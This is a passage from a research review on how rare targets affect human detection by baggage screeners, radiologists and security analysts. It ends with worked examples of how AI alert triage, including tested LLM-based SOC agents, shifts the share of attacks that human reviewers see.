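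According to *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a 2016 collection of conference abstracts, eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found that higher expected prevalence lengthened the search without changing accuracy. But even the lowest stated prevalence in the studies by Reed and colleagues was 30%, about a hundred times the cancer rate in breast screening.

The gap between clinic and laboratory may be smaller than these percentages suggest. *How one block of trials influences the next* notes that although cancer is rare in screening, perhaps 5–10% of cases look suspicious enough to need more tests, so radiologists say "yes" far more often than cancer occurs. If the criterion depends on how often people find something worth reporting, the relevant prevalence in Evans and colleagues' clinic may have been well above 1%. The relevant prevalence is similarly unclear for an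 analyst who escalates many odd-looking alerts but sees few attacks.

### Airport screeners and the measurement of sensitivity

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested people who had just learned the job. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-rays of five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners detected threats better when they were common, and the improvement carried over to the final set.

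The set with common threats always came late, so both the better detection in that set and the carry-over could be due to practice. Or seeing many threats may have made the screeners readier to report one. Because these screeners were new, we can't tell from their results whether years at a checkpoint would remove the effect.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) includes a 2020 experiment by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger with 71 working screeners, who had two years of experience on average. Each screener completed two one-hour sessions of simulated screening, three to five weeks apart. Threats appeared in 12.5% of bags in one session and 50% in the other, and half of the screeners began with the lower prevalence to control for order. The screeners found a smaller share of the threats when threats were rarer, and raised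 fewer false alarms. Professionals therefore showed the effect even at 12.5%, which is very high for an airport.

The ordinary d′ gave a strange result. It was higher when threats were rare, as if screeners became more skilled while also working faster. Buser and her co-authors think the fault lies in the measure. The formula for d′ assumes that the bell curves for harmless items and threats are equally wide. In baggage, the curve for threats is probably wider, perhaps because some threats are obvious and others barely recognisable. An alternative measure allows for this:

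d_a = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(F)]

Here *s* is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the threat curve. With *s* = 1, the formula reduces to d′. The experiment gave an *s* of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.89.

This means a stricter criterion lowers the hit rate by less. In the earlier example with equally wide curves, raising the criterion from 0 to 1 cut the hit rate from 84% to 50%. With an *s* of 0.65, the same drop in false alarms would cut it only to about 64%.

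The argument that rarity moved only the criterion is partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge. They estimated *s* from the difference between the two prevalence conditions by assuming that sensitivity was the same in both, so it is unsurprising that d_a then came out about equal. Sterchi and colleagues provide stronger support in earlier experiments, where they estimated *s* at around 0.6 by changing the instructions in one experiment and collecting confidence ratings in another.

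### An hour at the X-ray screen

European rules limit continuous screening of X-ray images to 20 minutes. The limit probably comes from older research on vigilance, in which people watched for brief, simple signals and began to miss more of them after 15 to 30 minutes. Airport screeners, however, make a decision about every bag, so they can still find the target after a moment's distraction.

The 2020 experiment also tested the time limit. One group worked for 60 minutes without stopping, and the other took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The hit rate did not fall detectably over the hour in either group, and breaks had no detectable effect on hits or false alarms. People without breaks reported more distress, which might matter over months of such work.

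Between the first and second 20 minutes, false alarms fell when threats were rare and rose when threats were common. Both rates were steady after that. Fatigue is a poor explanation for these opposite changes. The screeners were more likely learning from experience how often to expect a threat, even though the researchers had told them in advance. The low-prevalence effect can therefore develop gradually during a session with few targets, and a researcher who tested only that condition could mistake it for tiredness.

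Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, studied working screeners at an international airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners could inspect bags for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to sessions of about 20 minutes. All worked in a room away from the checkpoint. The researchers measured hits with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of threats into real X-ray images. About 2% of the images contained an inserted threat.

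The two groups found almost the same share of these threats, 85.5% in the longer sessions and 85.7% in the shorter ones. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners handled many images per minute, which affected about 15% of the images. Screeners also became faster over the session and sent fewer bags for a manual search, so they probably became more inclined to clear bags. The researchers could not confirm this because they had no record of which rejected bags contained a prohibited item.

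The screeners in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, so the data from the later minutes may come disproportionately from people who still felt alert. These sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average. The 15 screeners who were surveyed said, on average, that the work became difficult after about 39 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes. The evidence supports roughly that much, but it doesn't show that a compulsory hour would be safe.

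Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern in 2016 in four months of data from an Australian airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. Detection was stable when screeners handled fewer than about 5.4 images per minute, but declined over the session when they handled more. The size of the decline is unclear. Buser and colleagues report that the hit rate in busy sessions fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, but Buser elsewhere puts the total drop at about two percentage points. Meuter and Lacherez had no false alarm rate, so they could not separate a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion.

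An earlier laboratory study, by Ghylin and colleagues in 2007, measured both hit and false alarm rates while screeners worked through a simulated task for four hours. Buser reports that both rates fell between the first and fourth hours and that answers became faster, while a measure of sensitivity showed no significant change. Rare targets produce the same pattern.

### Hundreds of mammograms in a row

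Breast screening in England provides much larger samples. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the second reader should work through the batch in reverse. If attention fades during a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be least attentive when they reach the same women's mammograms. Reversing the second reader's order should mean that at least one reader is still fresh for those mammograms.

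The trial included about 1.19 million women at 46 centres. Cancer was detected in 0.88% of women when the two readers went through a batch in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a benefit of that size is unlikely. But the typical batch contained only 35 women, and at most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that reversing short batches doesn't help than that readers' attention doesn't fade.

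Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's data in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also knew which women had developed symptoms of cancer within three years of a clear result, so they could estimate misses as well as hits.

| Position since last break | Women recalled for tests | Average reading time |
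|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As readers worked through a batch, they became faster and recalled far fewer women, while the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. Recalls fell whether readers started from the beginning or the end of the batch, so the order of the patients cannot explain the trend. The recall rate rose again after a break, and rose more after a night's rest than after 20 minutes. The researchers attribute the pattern to a stricter criterion and a lower quitting threshold, with d′ unchanged.

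They also conclude that accuracy improves over a session, but their data are compatible both with no decline in detection and with a decline large enough to matter to patients. For every five extra cases, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

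This makes the result easier to reconcile with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss as a contrast. In that study, cancer detection fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases after a break. The English estimate compounds to a similar fall in detection, 4% over 100 cases, though only the Norwegian decline was statistically significant. In both studies, readers seem to gradually demand more evidence before recalling a woman, which prevents many needless recalls but may lead them to miss a few cancers.

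### What expertise protects against

Professional readers can evidently work for an hour or more without the steep decline seen in vigilance experiments. Skill may be only part of the reason, because radiologists can look at an image for as long as they need and take breaks when they want, which most participants in those experiments could not do. Among screeners, detection declined only in those who handled images at a high rate, so control over the pace may protect against decline as much as expertise does.

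That protection has limits over a whole shift. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 10 trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than 10 hours. Their first reading differed seriously from the final report in 2% of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. Hanna and colleagues found that serious discrepancies were also more common in longer and busier shifts, in a sample of 2.9 million examinations. Tiredness is not the only possible cause, because the cases that arrive late in a shift may be different. However, these shifts were much longer than any session in the screening studies.

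Experience seems to offer little protection against missing rare targets. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had spent years looking for cancer and still missed many cancers that their colleagues could see. Their experience may even have contributed to these misses, because someone who has read tens of thousands of clear mammograms has learned to expect the next one to be clear too.

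People with the same job also differ a great deal. In the four-month airport study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as all the measured conditions combined, including time on task and workload. A security team may therefore gain more from finding out which analysts are missing attacks than from limiting how long analysts spend on the queue.

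## What experiments with email, intrusion alerts and network monitoring have found

Researchers have also varied prevalence in security tasks, from sorting email to watching a display of network traffic. These experiments are smaller than the studies of screeners and radiologists, and most participants were students or volunteers. None of the tasks was a full alert investigation, in which an analyst spends minutes collecting evidence from several tools.

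### Malicious emails at three rates

In 2018, Sawyer and Hancock published an experiment in which people did simulated office work by email and some of the messages were attacks. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) describes the design. Thirty participants each judged 300 emails at their own pace, which took about an hour. The attacks were either phishing messages, which try to trick the reader into handing over information, or messages with a malicious program attached. They made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. Participants could start only after recognising at least 80% of the attacks in a practice set.

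Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1% prevalence, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. Mitroff and Biggs found a curve of the same form in the airport game, but they fitted it to 78 objects. Sawyer and Hancock had only three prevalence levels, and a curve with two adjustable constants will fit three points fairly easily. The result at 1% also depends on very few attacks. Only three of the 300 emails were attacks, so a group of ten people would have faced 30 in total.

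People responded most slowly when attacks were rarest. Quitting early makes people faster in visual search, so it doesn't easily explain this result. They may have hesitated over the few messages that looked wrong and then let them pass, which would fit a stricter criterion for reporting an attack, but response times alone can't establish that.

Earlier work found an effect in the same direction. In his doctoral dissertation, Sawyer (2015) found that people doing driving, battlefield and cyberattack tasks were more accurate when targets were more common. They also rated the work as more demanding when targets were more common, so their higher accuracy was not due to the task becoming easier.

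### The prevalence paradox

Sawyer and Hancock warned that if software blocks most attacks before they reach a person, the person sees fewer and becomes more likely to miss those that remain. They called this the "prevalence paradox".

The paradox concerns the share of attacks that a person misses, and the number missed can fall even when that share rises. Someone who receives 60 attacks in 300 emails and misses 5% of them lets three through. If a filter leaves three attacks, the person could miss all of them and be no worse off. So filtering can still be worthwhile, but a filter may help less than its designers expect if they assume that people will stay as good at catching the remaining attacks.

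Sawyer and Hancock also warned that an adversary could create these conditions on purpose to attack the person rather than the software. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, described one method, which they called a "prevalence denial attack". The attacker floods a network with activity that sets off the detection tools but that a person can easily recognise as harmless. Real attacks then make up a smaller share of what defenders review, so defenders should miss more of them.

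They did not test such an attack, and it would require many extra alerts. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with ten real ones, the attacker would have to add 9,000 harmless alerts to lower the prevalence from 1% to 0.1%. A flood of that size would probably attract attention, and if the alerts resembled each other, the team could suppress them with one rule. The flood could still make analysts miss real attacks by overloading them, but then the cause would be their workload, whether or not their criterion shifted.

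### Watching a stream of network traffic

In the same article, Sawyer and colleagues reported an experiment on simulated network monitoring, apparently the one that Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2014) had presented at a conference under the same main title. Twenty-four volunteers from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area spent 40 minutes watching columns of internet addresses and port numbers (which identify the service that a connection uses). New entries appeared at the top and pushed the older ones down. Participants had to press a key within three seconds whenever a new entry exactly matched one further down the same column.

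The researchers varied signal probability, their term for prevalence, and event rate. Signal probability was the share of updates that contained a match, either 5% or 20%. Event rate was the number of updates per minute, either eight or 16. Six people worked in each of the four conditions, and nobody received feedback after training. The table gives the average hit rates.

| | Matches in 20% of updates | Matches in 5% of updates |
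|---|---|---|
| 8 updates per minute | 89% | 89% |
| 16 updates per minute | 77% | 56% |

Rarity made no difference at the slower pace, but at the faster pace people missed 44% of the rarer matches and 23% of the more common ones. Long waits between matches can't explain this. The rarer matches appeared about every 75 seconds at the faster pace and about every 150 seconds at the slower pace, where people found nearly all of them.

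Rarity may harm detection even when people are not short of time, so analysts who can set their own pace may also be affected. The evidence that rarity mattered more at the faster pace narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), and six people per condition is too few to be confident that rarity had no effect at the slower pace.

The hit rate stayed at about 80% for half an hour and then fell to 69% in the last ten minutes, a vigilance decrement. False alarms were below 1% overall and the researchers did not analyse them, so the experiment does not separate a change in sensitivity from a change in the criterion.

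The task is a poor imitation of security work. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledged that software could easily find the matches, but they meant the task to represent the period after a new kind of attack appears and before anyone has written a rule to detect it. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, criticise the older military tasks because they fit on one screen and require no security skills. Their replacement spreads the work over three monitors. Performance improved over time when they kept the task at maximum difficulty, and declined when they raised the difficulty gradually. They studied time on task, not prevalence, but their results are a reason to doubt that the late drop in the Air Force task would appear in all network monitoring.

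### Judging "impossible travel" alerts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, used a task closer to an analyst's first decision about an alert. They analysed the answers of 51 people, most of them students, who played junior analysts and had to escalate or dismiss 50 alerts about "impossible travel". A tool raises such an alert when one account logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time, such as Seattle and Moscow within two hours. Somebody may have stolen the password, or the user may have connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another city.

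Each alert listed the two cities, the time between logins, the numbers of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN. Participants had a "security playbook" with guidance on interpreting these details and a list of typical travel times. They received no feedback during the main task and were not told how many alerts were real.

In one group, half of the alerts were benign. In the other, 86% were, which left only seven attacks to find. The groups' hit rates did not differ significantly (p = .098). The group with rare attacks had a slightly higher median hit rate (86% against 83%) but a lower mean (69% against 78%). Layman and Roden concluded that their results do not support the hypothesis that people find a smaller share of attacks when more alerts are benign. They point out that Sawyer and Hancock saw the effect only when 99%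 of the emails were harmless, and suggest that attacks may have to be that rare before it appears.

This result is the main evidence against a low-prevalence effect in alert review, but it is weak. On average, the share of missed attacks rose from 22% to 31% when attacks were rare, the same nine-point rise that Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 when prevalence fell from 50% to 10%. Based on a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 21 points lower to 3 points higher when attacks are rare. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or with one more than twice as large as in the 2005 comparison.

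A prevalence of 14% is also far above that of most real queues. But this doesn't fully explain the null result, because the working screeners that Buser and colleagues tested found a smaller share of threats at 12.5% than at 50%. With enough participants, an experiment at 14% could have shown a similar drop. The lack of feedback may have made any drop smaller, as the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues would suggest.

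Layman and Roden found that precision, the share of escalated alerts that were real attacks, was significantly lower among people who saw few attacks. It averaged 42% in that group and 80% among people who saw more. They suggest that people who saw more attacks became better at recognising benign alerts, or that people who saw few escalated doubtful cases to be safe.

Precision fell mainly because the other group had more benign alerts to escalate by mistake, so neither explanation is necessary. The 50% group had a hit rate of 78% and overall accuracy of 75%, which means it wrongly escalated about 28% of its benign alerts. At those rates, someone given the other group's queue would escalate five or six of the seven attacks and 12 of the 43 benign alerts, a precision of about 31%. The participants who had that queue did slightly better.

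By the same arithmetic, the group with rare attacks had a false alarm rate of about 23%. Its hit rate and false alarm rate were therefore both lower, which is the usual pattern at low prevalence. The criterion, c, rises from about −0.1 to 0.1, while sensitivity, d′, falls only from 1.4 to 1.2. These values come from group averages and the shift in c is small, so they are at most weak evidence of a stricter criterion.

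### Five alerts that may have changed sides

Roden's thesis appears to describe the same experiment. The group sizes and average completion times match, but the hit rates point in opposite directions.

| | Attacks among the 50 alerts, rare group | Mean hit rate, common attacks | Mean hit rate, rare attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roden | 2 | 84% | 98% |
| Layman and Roden | 7 | 78% | 69% |

Both accounts imply a pool of 73 different alerts. Roden treated 25 of them as attacks and the later paper treats 30 as attacks, so five alerts seem to have been relabelled from benign to malicious. Under the original labels, people who rarely saw attacks found almost all of them, but there were only two to find, and Roden had deliberately made one of those obvious. Because the direction of the result depends on how five alerts are labelled, the experiment can't settle whether people miss more attacks when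 attacks are rare.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to prevalence. Layman and Roden describe the assignment as random, but Roden reports that he accidentally gave all 20 students in one class the version with common attacks. He then used the remaining participants to balance the groups. Most of the people who volunteered individually were in the group with rare attacks, and these volunteers took about 24 minutes on average, compared with about 17 for all participants.

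This is a problem for the paper's other significant result, that the group with rare attacks took about 40% longer. Rarity may have slowed people down because they had seen too few attacks to know what one looked like, or that group may have contained more people who cared about the task.

### Learning from rare examples

Researchers in most of these experiments told participants how to recognise an attack. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012) tested how well people learn this for themselves when attacks are rare. Their 38 participants saw lists of 25 network events, with a new event every four seconds, and ticked those they considered threats. They had to discover that an event counted as a threat when someone outside the company had started it and it had also triggered an alert.

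Everyone practised on ten lists. After each list, they learned how many hits, misses and false alarms they had made, but not which events these were. One group practised with three threats per list (12%) and the other with 13 (52%). Both groups then took the same kind of test, with eight threats among 25 events (32%).

People who had practised with rare threats found 37% of the threats in the test, compared with 81% for the other group. Their false alarm rate was 4%, compared with 8%, but this difference was not significant. These averages give a d′ of about 1.4 for the group that practised with rare threats and 2.3 for the other group, while c is about 1.0 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. So the first group had learned less about what a threat was and was also more reluctant to report one, even though threats were equally common in both groups' tests.

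The participants' notes suggest that those who practised with rare threats went wrong by often relying on the word "malicious" in an event's description, which was not a dependable sign of a threat. Those who practised with common threats paid more attention to whether the user was an outsider and whether there was an alert, the two things that mattered.

Dutt and colleagues then built a model of these decisions. (It is simpler than their cognitive model of 2011, which gave simulated analysts a memory containing either mostly threats or mostly harmless events.) The 2012 model labels an event a threat when

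*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … > threshold

Each *x* stands for a cue, such as an outside user. It equals 1 if the cue is present and the simulated person notices it, and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* come from how often participants mentioned each cue in their notes. The researchers adjusted the threshold and the probability of noticing each cue until the model's hits and false alarms matched those of the participants in training. In the version for people who practised with common threats, an outside user had a weight of 0.53 and the threshold was about 0.3, so that cue alone was enough to exceed it. The simulated person noticed the cue 76% of the time, compared with 50% in the version for people who practised with rare threats.

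The researchers used the model to predict performance at a prevalence of 4%. The predicted hit rate was 76% after practice with common threats and 46% after practice with rare ones, with false alarm rates of 16% and 4%. In 1,000 events with 40 threats, people who had practiced with common threats would find about 12 more threats and raise about 115 more false alarms than people who had practiced with rare ones. In another simulation, halving the amount of practice lowered the hit rates to 67% and 37% and raised the false alarm rates.

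We can infer little from these predictions about how a trained analyst would respond to a drop in prevalence. The model's weights and threshold stay the same when threats become rarer, so it cannot represent a person whose criterion drifts during the work. The experiment does show that people can be worse at detecting rare threats because they have seen fewer examples. A new analyst who has never seen a real attack of a certain kind may therefore miss one, even with a very low criterion.

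### One target in a thousand

Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human Performance*, tested much rarer targets without asking anyone to complete tens of thousands of trials. At Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, each participant spent about two hours on 1,000 searches for a letter T among Ls. Depending on the condition, the T appeared in 500, 100, 10 or just one of the trials. The last trial always contained a T, so the researchers could compare people's answers to it after many, few or no earlier targets.

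Overall detection followed the expected pattern, but detection on the final trial did not. The researchers could not calculate a criterion or d′ for the rarest condition because each person in it provided only one hit or one miss. A design like this needs many participants, though few trials from each.

Speed and colleagues then used the same four prevalence levels with videos of alarms on the perimeter of a simulated facility. Birds, other animals and weather caused the harmless alarms. The researchers had wanted to test security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff, and 12 people took part. The intruders were too easy to spot, but the results still showed the expected patterns, especially in people's bias towards "no threat". With so few people and such easy videos, the experiment adds only a little to the evidence from visual search.

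### How junior analysts investigate

*Give Me Structure* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) tested ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC in the Netherlands. The researchers took 178 alerts from a customer's network. Real attacks were too rare to provide enough examples, so the researchers generated another 22 alerts by replaying recorded traffic from ten malware attacks. Each analyst judged 80 of the 200 alerts in a copy of their normal working environment and wrote down their reasons. Five analysts followed a new 13-step process, and the other five worked as usual.

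The analysts who worked as usual missed 15 of 44 attack alerts (34%) and wrongly escalated three of 56 benign ones (5%). These rates give a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 0.6, which means the analysts leaned towards "harmless" even though 11% of the alerts were real. Kersten and colleagues did not vary prevalence, so it is unclear how much rarity contributed. The analysts may have brought expectations from their daily work, where real attacks were much less common.

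Analysts without the process typically dismissed an alert after a single step, according to their written reasons. One closed a real alert about malware contacting its operators because the connection contained ten packets (small units of network data), fewer than 50. The researchers later learned that the SOC used 50 as a rough guide for a different attack, password guessing. Two others dismissed a real alert of a type that had often been benign.

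Analysts who followed the process missed only five of the 44 attack alerts (11%), with the same number of false alarms on the 56 benign ones. This suggests that incomplete investigation had caused some of the misses. But the analysts were not assigned to groups at random. The first five recruits received the process along with extra training from a more senior analyst, and the next five received neither.

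Analysts who used the process may also have become more willing to escalate alerts. Kersten and colleagues had a senior analyst label only 50 of the 200 alerts, including all those from the replayed attacks. On the other 150, which were presumably mostly benign, analysts with the process escalated 25 times in 300 judgments, compared with 15 times for analysts without it. Their higher hit rate was therefore probably not due only to a better search for evidence.

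In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) had five junior analysts think aloud during 400 investigations. The alerts were the same mix of 178 ordinary alerts and 22 from replayed attacks, so the two studies may not be fully independent. The researchers transcribed the recordings and coded every action and piece of information the analysts mentioned.

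The median investigation took four actions, while the median for real attacks was eight. Analysts looked at the context of an alert, such as the connection logs, in 97% of investigations, but they considered evidence about the attack or the attacker in only 58%, and related or earlier alerts in 48%. Many had a quick way to dismiss the alert in mind from the start. One analyst began investigating a scan alert by checking whether the targeted machine had replied, hoping it hadn't. In 24 investigations of benign alerts, analysts cited a "404" response, meaning the requested page did not exist, as a direct reason to dismiss the alert.

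A short investigation can be enough. For example, if a machine never answered a scan, the scan failed, and checking the attacker's reputation would waste time. The 2025 paper does not report how many attacks the analysts missed, so it cannot show whether shorter investigations were less accurate. The extra effort analysts spent on attack alerts suggests that they keep investigating when something looks wrong, but they could still miss an attack that looks harmless at the first check.

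Four other analysts later used a tool that showed the same types of information beside each alert. They rarely dismissed an alert after one action, and they needed fewer actions for real attacks, with a median of 5.5. Early dismissal therefore seems to depend partly on how much effort the next check requires.

### Which causes could carry over from visual search

Baggage screeners decide from the image alone, whereas security analysts start with a few lines of alert text and have to choose what else to collect. This difference is a good reason not to apply miss rates from visual search to a SOC, but the causes of those misses may still be present there.

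Early stopping could easily occur in alert review, and there may be more room for it than in searching an image. Suppose a further check would expose half of the attacks among alerts that look harmless so far. If 10% of those alerts are real attacks, analysts would find one in every 20 checks, but if only 1% are, they would find one in every 200, with each check taking just as long. Analysts who notice how rarely extra checks reveal an attack will probably do fewer of them, just as searchers stop looking sooner when targets are rare.

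In both the email and the impossible-travel experiments, people who saw few attacks responded more slowly, which seems to count against early stopping as an explanation. But participants had little to skip, because the impossible-travel task put nearly all the evidence on one page and most of an email is also visible at once. Early stopping should matter more when each new piece of evidence requires another query or tool, and neither experiment tested that.

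Analysts may also miss attacks because they apply a strict criterion, requiring strong evidence before they call an alert an attack. Analysts in the 2023 study by Kersten and colleagues knew that alerts based on JA3, a fingerprint of the software that opens an encrypted connection, were usually benign. Two dismissed a real one despite concrete evidence that a suspicious address had connected to the machine. They may have seen this evidence and discounted it, or never looked for it, so the case fits a strict criterion and early stopping equally well. An analyst who followed the process also expected the alert to be harmless, remarking, "It's weird. JA3 is never interesting for us", but escalated it because of the other evidence.

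Hasty key presses are a much less likely cause. Participants in Layman and Roden's experiment could return to any alert and change their answer, as could Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who corrected most of their misses of the rarest targets. Layman and Roden recorded changes to only ten of 2,704 answers, and some of these were changes in confidence. If slips had caused many of the misses, more participants would probably have gone back to correct them. Layman and Roden's participants spent only about 16 to 21 seconds on each alert, while Kersten and colleagues planned about ten minutes per alert for working analysts.

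It is therefore reasonable to expect analysts to miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are very rare, but these experiments don't give a usable estimate of how much larger. Only the email experiment found a clear effect at 1% prevalence, and its participants were not investigating alerts. Kersten and colleagues studied people investigating alerts, but did not vary the prevalence of attacks.

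The JA3 case also suggests that analysts learn a separate expectation for each type of alert. Two queues with the same overall share of attacks could therefore have quite different miss rates if the attacks in one mostly set off alerts that the team has learned to ignore.

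## How an AI filter changes the share of attacks in each queue

AI triage splits alerts into an escalated queue and a closed queue with very different shares of attacks, though the total number of attacks that set off alerts stays the same. Analysts may see attacks much more often in the escalated queue than they did before triage, but hardly ever when they check the closed alerts.

### One day with 10,000 alerts

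Suppose an organisation gets 10,000 alerts a day and 20 of them come from attacks, a prevalence of 0.2%. In this invented example, its AI system escalates 90% of the attacks and 2% of the benign alerts.

| Stream | Attacks per day | Alerts per day | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before triage | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Escalated queue | 18 | about 218 | 8.3% |
| Closed alerts | 2 | about 9,782 | 0.02% |
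| Audit sample (5% of closed alerts) | 0.1 | about 489 | 0.02% |

Prevalence is about forty times higher in the escalated queue than in the original one, and about ten times lower among the closed alerts. The general rule is simplest in terms of odds (attacks divided by benign alerts):

odds in the escalated queue = original odds × (share of attacks escalated / share of benign alerts escalated)

odds among closed alerts = original odds × (share of attacks closed / share of benign alerts closed)

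The multipliers here are 0.9/0.02 = 45 and 0.1/0.98, or about 0.1.

A person who audits 5% of the closed alerts reads 489 a day, and this sample includes an attack about once every ten days. If the auditor misses 30% of attacks, they find one about every two weeks, after reading about 7,000 alerts. The real miss rate is probably higher, because Wolfe and colleagues found the 30% rate at 1% prevalence, and attacks in the audit sample are about fifty times rarer.

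A better AI system makes the auditor's job harder. If it escalated 99% of the attacks, the audit sample would contain an attack only once in 100 days.

Some filters, such as email gateways, block attacks before anyone sees them. If such a filter stops 95% of the 20 attacks and lets everything harmless through, people receive one attack among 9,981 items (0.01%). They have no escalated queue in which attacks are common. Sawyer and Hancock's prevalence paradox arises in this situation.

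According to the formula for the ideal criterion, reviewers should behave differently in the two queues. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. In the escalated queue, the ideal c is about −1.1, and the reviewer finds 98% of the attacks but also flags about half of the benign alerts. Among the closed alerts, the ideal c is about 1.9, and the same reviewer finds only 17% of the attacks. An auditor of closed alerts can therefore miss most of the attacks without being careless or badly calibrated.

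Triage can still reduce the total number of missed attacks. If analysts read all 10,000 alerts and missed 30% of the attacks, they would miss six. The AI system misses two, so triage lowers the total if analysts miss fewer than four of the 18 they receive. In the 2005 experiment, people missed 16% of targets at 10% prevalence. At that rate, analysts would miss about three of the 18, for a total of five. That is a small gain, but no team reads 10,000 alerts a day with equal care, so a team without triage would probably miss more than six.

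### A filter that made attacks rarer in the human queue

A filter raises prevalence in the human queue only if it passes on a larger share of the attacks than of the benign alerts. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a transformer model for cybersecurity, reports a test in which the model did not meet this condition. The researchers combined about 1.6 million alerts into 47,064 groups by machine, signature and five-minute period. Of these groups, 1,621 (3.4%) were attacks.

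When the model picked about a quarter of the groups for review, its selection included only 6.0% of the attack groups. A random selection would have included about 25%, and ranking the groups by simple counts kept 42.4%. Attack groups made up about 0.8% of the model's selection, less than a quarter of their share before filtering. An analyst who reviewed only that selection would not have seen the other 94% of attack groups.

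The model had only signatures and rough counts, so the result is weak evidence about systems that can look up more. But it does mean that a shorter queue doesn't necessarily have a higher prevalence of attacks.

### AI triage tested on known attacks

The most informative independent test is reported in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by an attack. AI agents received one alert at a time, searched the SIEM for evidence, and escalated or closed the alert. The study compared five common ways of organising such an agent, all built on the language model GPT-4.1.

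The five approaches escalated between 8.5% and 14.0% of the alerts and missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attacks. The simplest, which made a few searches and answered in one pass, missed the fewest attacks. Two others reviewed their own verdicts before finishing, which made their results worse. One of these corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to avoid these failures. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or requests more searches. AIDA closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It escalated 18.4% of the alerts and missed 3.1% of the attacks.

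By these counts, attacks made up 18% of the original sample, about 8% of the alerts that the simplest approach closed, and about 0.7% of those that AIDA closed. If AIDA performed as well in the 10,000-alert example, it would close an attack roughly every day and a half, and the audit sample would contain one about once a month.

A working SOC would probably see different rates. All but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, an early and fairly noisy stage of an attack. The researchers built AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts, so it probably did better on them than it would on new ones. The simpler approaches might do better with a current model than with GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

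Other evidence is more limited. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a test on six synthetic alerts in which an AI triage agent found every attack and a rule-based system found 75%, a difference of one alert.

*CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system by Turcotte and colleagues that imitates analysts' decisions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones, and lists it among systems that report low miss rates. A miss rate depends on who decides which alerts were attacks. If the labels come from analysts' past decisions, an attack that analysts wrongly closed is labeled benign, and closing a similar attack is scored as correct.

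### What a vendor's figures add

*Ignored low-priority alerts fuel real enterprise breaches* (Williams, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer analysed more than 25 million alerts from its customers in 2025. Intezer said that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with alerts that security tools had labelled low-severity or informational, or about 50 threats per organisation per year.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If 50 threats are 1% of the total, a typical organisation has about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, or 14 a day. Either Intezer counts many minor events as incidents or the 50 has some other basis. Intezer also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to investigate every alert.

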